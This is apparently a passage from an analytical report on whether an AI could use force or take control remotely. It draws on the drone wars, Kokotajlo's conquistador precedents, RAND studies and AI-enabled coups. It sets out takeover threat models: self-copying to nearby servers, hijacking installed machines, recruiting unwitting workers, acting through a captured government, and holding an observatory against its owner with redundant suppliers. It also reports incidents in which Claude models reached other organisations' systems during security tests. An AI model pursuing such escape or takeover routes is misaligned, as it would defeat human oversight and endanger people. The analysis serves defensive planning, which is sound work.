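| Informants and local partners | Partly, where the target leaves traces in records the attacker can reach | Software can search phone records, video and satellite images, but cannot recover what nobody recorded |

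## What the drone record implies for an AI using force at a distance

Suppose that an AI system running in a data centre tried to use force on the other side of the world, against the wishes of the people there. The drone wars suggest an argument that it would find this difficult:

1. An AI in a data centre, like a crew in Nevada, can send commands almost anywhere at little cost.
2. Physical effects need machines, energy, access and knowledge at the place where they happen.
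3. In the drone wars, those things came from airfields, host governments, informants and local partners.
4. An AI would therefore need local substitutes, and other people could refuse to supply them or cut them off.

No AI is known to have tried to seize or hold a place by force. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. The argument from drones is only about access to real-world systems. It assumes an AI capable and hostile enough to try using force, and concerns what that AI would still lack.

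### Copies closer to the target

Sending commands may be even easier for an AI than for a drone crew, because an AI can copy itself to a computer near the target. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and a rogue model could spread to whatever servers it had access to. A one-terabyte model, a size chosen for illustration, would take about 2.2 hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy could work without a transatlantic cable or a relay like Ramstein, and it would keep running if someone cut off the original.

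An AI using force at a distance would still need somewhere to run. Large models need specialised chips, electricity and cooling, all of which somebody owns, so the AI would depend on a server instead of a relay. Copying the AI would mainly add capacity for work that people can already do remotely, such as watching video, and the copies could not do physical work such as refuelling a Reaper drone.

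### Machines that are already there

The biggest weakness in the analogy is that an AI may not have to send a machine. Computers control pumps, power stations, vehicles and warehouse robots, and breaking into a computer requires no runway or overflight permission. The owner has already installed the machine and pays for its power and repairs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. In every incident a single copy was pursuing its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination between copies and no attempt at concealment. The models were running without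 the safeguards of the released versions. The incidents show that an AI can reach distant computers without the owner's consent, but they are weaker evidence about force, because the models were not pursuing aims of their own and the harm was to software, data and accounts.

A hijacked machine is limited to the abilities it was built with. Stopping a pump could harm a town, but a pump cannot guard a gate or search a house, as a robot with arms and legs might. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research institute RAND, warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. It compares such a robot to a disloyal employee, since it would already be inside the home, port or refinery. Ukraine had to smuggle its drones to the edge of Russian airfields, whereas the robot's owner would have bought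 it and brought it in.

The warning is about robots with good mobility and dexterity controlled by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Few robots now in use are that mobile and dexterous. A household robot also depends on its owner for charging and repair, and a frightened owner can stop providing both. The danger is greatest if many machines suddenly attack at once, before their owners understand what is happening.

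### Easier targets and looser rules

Finding a particular person would often be easier for an AI than it was for the United States in rural Yemen, where phone data was scarce. In a modern city, people leave traces in phone networks, security cameras, payment systems and cars. An AI could search these records much faster than human analysts if it could buy, steal or demand access to them. It would need informants mainly to find people who avoid leaving such traces.

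A hostile AI might also act on evidence that American officials would reject. In the earlier example of 40 leads a year, the stricter threshold allowed only 10 strikes, but an attacker indifferent to killing the wrong person could act on all 40. The CIA's signature strikes relaxed the standard of evidence to some extent.

Looser targeting rules reduce an attacker's need for informants but not its need for fuel or runways. They can also lead partners to withdraw their help, as Pakistan did when it closed its supply roads after American aircraft killed Pakistani soldiers. An AI that depended on local help would therefore have a practical reason to limit its use of force, even if it had no moral reason.

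### Killing people and controlling a country

The American strikes mostly targeted individuals and small groups and did not give the United States control of the land. The Houthis took Yemen's capital and the Taliban took Kabul while American drones were still flying over both countries. Governing a place takes people or machines on the streets that can see what residents are doing and make them act differently.

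James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, found in 1995 that outside forces keeping order in difficult cases, such as Malaya and Northern Ireland, had numbered about 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, Yemen's 25 million people would require a force of 500,000. The ratio is only a rule of thumb, and an AI with good surveillance might manage with fewer. But a few hundred people sustain a drone orbit, which is so far below 500,000 that the drone wars probably understate what an AI would need to rule.

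Fear can replace some presence on the ground. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army, defending a country of nearly nine million, surrendered within a day. But German troops were already fighting in the city and ready to occupy it. In Waziristan, the fear of drones weakened militants but didn't put anyone else in charge.

An AI that wanted to kill everyone would not have to govern anyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues started from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they concluded nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but they could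 not rule out extinction in the other two scenarios.

In all three scenarios, the AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, and the ability to get help from people while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without people, because after enough deaths the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. An attack that succeeded too early would therefore cut off the AI's own electricity. In the pandemic scenario, the AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to do physical work.

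Extinction is much harder to achieve than conquest, however. An AI that left most people alive could keep the power-station workers and mechanics it needed. Dependence on human labour is therefore a strong argument against an early extinction, but a weaker one against a takeover in which people keep working because they do not know whom they are working for or are afraid to stop.

### People who work for an AI

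AI agents already hire people for physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise jobs and pay whoever does them. That month Semafor reported more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. By July more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform's own count, reported in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

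Sign-up figures do not show how much work gets done. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that researchers found only 83 visible profiles when the site was claiming more than 70,000 people. A $40 job to collect a parcel attracted 30 applicants but was not completed. The agents usually work for a company or developer, as JURIST notes, so much of this is people hiring other people through software. RentAHuman has three employees and is running further trials, including an AI-managed laundromat, according to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator. These trials may show whether an agent can keep a physical business running, which is much harder than placing an order.

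The truck drivers Ukraine hired are better evidence that people will carry out part of a violent plan for pay without knowing what the plan is. An AI could recruit people in the same way, and could talk to thousands of them at once.

An AI would also struggle to check what it was told, as the CIA did before the bombing at Khost. If it never met its workers, it would have to rely on photographs, location data and the word of other workers, any of which might be false. A worker could take the money and stay at home, or call the police.

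### Allies in the conquest of Mexico

Conquerors have often recruited whole factions, which is faster than hiring strangers job by job. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used three early sixteenth-century conquests to argue that a small AI could take over without overwhelming technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He made his final assault on the Aztec capital two years later with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up at most about 1 per cent of his army. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca empire with 168 soldiers by taking its emperor hostage and giving orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a force that usually numbered about 1,000.

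Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with somewhat better technology and greater skill in strategy and diplomacy, partly because Europeans had practised in earlier conquests. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later that year, describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies who can fight in the next battle. Cortés's army grew to between 160 and 400 times its original size, and a force that doubled after each success would need seven to nine successes to grow that much.

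Readers objected that smallpox was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. It killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and it wrecked the Aztec chain of command. One reader added that Africans had immunity to the same diseases, and that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's campaign best answers the objection, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. It is also the least complete of the three conquests, since he wanted to hold ports rather than rule the empires behind them.

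Another objection was that conquered land takes more resources to hold than it yields. Kokotajlo answered that the conquerors quickly turned defeated peoples into soldiers and police. The Spanish left many local rulers in place and collected tribute through them. This took fewer resources, but Spain was slow to gain direct control as a result.

All three commanders were physically present, which limits what we can learn about remote force from their success. Cortés destroyed his own ships and depended on Mexican food and allies. He could meet the leaders of Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered him after a defeat, and they could watch him fight. The conquests are good evidence that local allies can replace an army from home, but not much evidence that someone an ocean away could win those allies. An AI could speak to every faction in that faction's language at any hour, but it would share none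 of the danger, and the factions might doubt its promises. They would have reason to, since the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies.

Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war between people and "humans-with-AI-advisers" rather than between people and robots. In such a war, the AI's side would have airfields, mechanics and informants from the start, because its human members would supply them. Those members could also leave. Some of the city-states that joined Cortés later abandoned him, much as Pakistan reduced its help to the CIA when its interests changed.

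### Governments that already have bases

A powerful state already has foreign bases, informants and an air force, and whoever gained control of it would inherit them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examine this kind of takeover in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They focus mainly on a few people, such as a head of state or the leaders of an AI company, using AI to seize power. Such groups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and a coup can fail when they refuse.

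Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to themselves. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that armies later use. A few people might also have sole access to AI that is better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They recommend rules against such uses, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers.

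The staffing of a Reaper orbit gives a rough idea of how many people software could replace. If software cut the staff by about two-thirds, as in the earlier calculation, fewer people would be able to refuse an order, and most of those left would be mechanics who know little about the target. Software would first replace the analysts and camera operators, who are most likely to notice that a targeted car belongs to an aid worker.

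An AI with its own aims could use the same route if people were used to obeying orders that came through it. A leader who had replaced most officials with AI would have few people left to check what the AI was doing. Host countries could still close the bases on their territory, but they would first have to find out that the AI was making the decisions.

Robots could eventually reduce the need for obedient people as well. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI would first direct human workers and later replace them with robots, and that robot-run factories might then double in number about once a year. At that rate, one million robots would become about a billion in ten years. Growth on that scale would require mines, power stations and land, and would be impossible to hide.

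Governments might still approve it. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four colleagues, rivalry between the United States and China leads both governments to let AI run industrial zones full of robots. In one of the two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone once it no longer needs them. The scenario is a forecast, not evidence, but it shows a weakness in the argument from dependence. A government can refuse only while the AI still needs something from it, and during that time the AI may be well behaved and profitable.

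### Holding one site for a month

Suppose an AI wants to hold a mountain observatory 5,000 kilometres from its data centre for 30 days, deciding who enters and keeping the telescope running, although the owner has told it to stop. Its commands can reach the observatory by fibre-optic cable in about 0.025 seconds, but everything else it needs must already be there or come up the road.

| What the AI needs | Usual source | Who could say no |
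|---|---|---|
| A data link, or a computer on the site | Cable, phone mast or satellite | The network company; the computer's owner |
| Electricity | The grid or a generator | The power company; the fuel dealer |
| A way in | A lease, keys and door codes | The owner; a court |
| Hands for repairs and guarding | Staff, contractors or robots | Each worker; the robots' maker or owner |
| Food and spare parts | Deliveries by road | The driver; whoever controls the road |
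| Money | A bank account or a sponsor | The bank; the sponsor |
| Knowledge of who is coming | Cameras, staff and neighbours | The cameras' owners; anyone who stays silent |
| Toleration | The local authorities | The police; the government |

Guarding just the gate takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Robots also need relief while they charge. If each robot works for two hours and then charges for one, the gate takes 1.5 robots. An orbit takes more than one drone for the same reason.

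An AI that rented the observatory with the owner's agreement would need nearly all the same things and would probably get them, because nobody would have a reason to refuse ordinary business like paying the electricity bill or hiring a caretaker. The difficulty in the example comes from opposition. Once the owner objects publicly, each supplier has to choose a side, and the police can block the only road.

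The number of alternative suppliers then matters a great deal. Suppose that every supplier has a 1 per cent chance each day of withdrawing for good. The chance that one supplier lasts 30 days is 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. If the AI has k independent suppliers for each of its eight needs, the chance that every need is still met at the end of the month is

P = (1 − 0.26ᵏ)⁸

P is 9 per cent with one supplier for each need, 57 per cent with two and 87 per cent with three. Spare runways in Afghanistan protected the CIA in the same way when it lost Shamsi.

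These figures assume that the suppliers act independently, but they would not if someone warned them all. If there is a 50 per cent chance of an alarm that makes every supplier withdraw, P with three suppliers falls from 87 to 43 per cent, and adding suppliers cannot raise it above 50. A shared warning can therefore lower P more than making any single supplier stricter.

Stored supplies could also outlast some refusals for a month. If the observatory uses 10 kilowatts on average, a diesel generator would burn roughly 2,200 litres in 30 days, and one delivery could bring that much. The power company could then cut off the site's electricity with little effect. The fuel dealer could have stopped the plan, but only by refusing an ordinary order before anyone had objected. Holding the site for a year would take about 26,000 litres and many more visits from drivers and repairers.

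### Where defenders could refuse

The needs that leave visible traces are the most useful to defenders, and several of them are shrinking.

| Dependence | Warning or point of refusal | Direction by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and electricity | Data-centre owners can notice unexplained use and disconnect machines | Still needed, but copies can run in several places |
| Control link | Network operators can cut it | Shrinking, as software on the spot can do more |
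| Knowledge of the target | Owners of phone records and cameras can restrict access | Shrinking wherever people leave many traces |
| Human hands | Workers, hiring sites and banks can ask who the customer is | Hiring is easier, but few completed jobs are on record |
| Machines on the spot | Owners can switch them off; makers can control updates | More robots each year, most with limited abilities |
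| Fuel, repair and transport | Suppliers can stop deliveries | Hardly changed |
| Government permission | Governments can close bases and airspace | Hardly changed, unless the AI acts through a government |

Refusal works only if the refuser can enforce it. Niger's government could enforce its refusal, but Pakistan's parliament voted against drone strikes and the strikes continued. An AI's off switch is like that vote if it works through software the AI may control. A breaker that a person can pull by hand is more like closing a runway.

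People also need to know what they are refusing. RAND tested this in four runs of an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played senior American officials facing a huge cyberattack, and learned only in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan to find, track and shut down compromised machines, including robots. They thought the United States had no such plan. A two-hour exercise cannot show how a real crisis would unfold, but it is plausible that officials would need to identify the attacker first. In the observatory example, if people were warned about the wrong culprit, the suppliers that needed to stop deliveries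 would continue them.

Waiting until an AI has spread around the world would leave governments with much worse options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one. It would take about 150 explosions to strongly affect just a tenth of the world's land, and buildings would still shield many computers. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. The internet has too many routes to shut down reliably, and the hunting programs could themselves escape control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable and that governments should plan and coordinate beforehand.

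That study covers only methods with worldwide reach, so it leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network. Vermeer accepts that such measures are probably critical to a wider strategy. Niger's eviction of the drones supports this, because it worked without action elsewhere. Local refusals would be less effective against an AI with copies in many countries, unless governments had agreed in advance to act together. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, likewise call for emergency procedures to be ready before an AI escapes human oversight.

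An AI using force at a distance is likely to become less dependent on people on the ground, but limits on robots could help preserve that dependence. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots for specialised jobs, setting minimum levels of security, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A machine that can only move boxes in one warehouse is of little use for holding an observatory, no matter who controls the machine. The drawback is that general-purpose robots may be worth more to their owners, and a country that restricts them could fall behind one that does not. Vermeer and colleagues found few restrictions, if any, that would avoid this drawback, but they warn that governments will probably be too late if they wait until the robots are in use.
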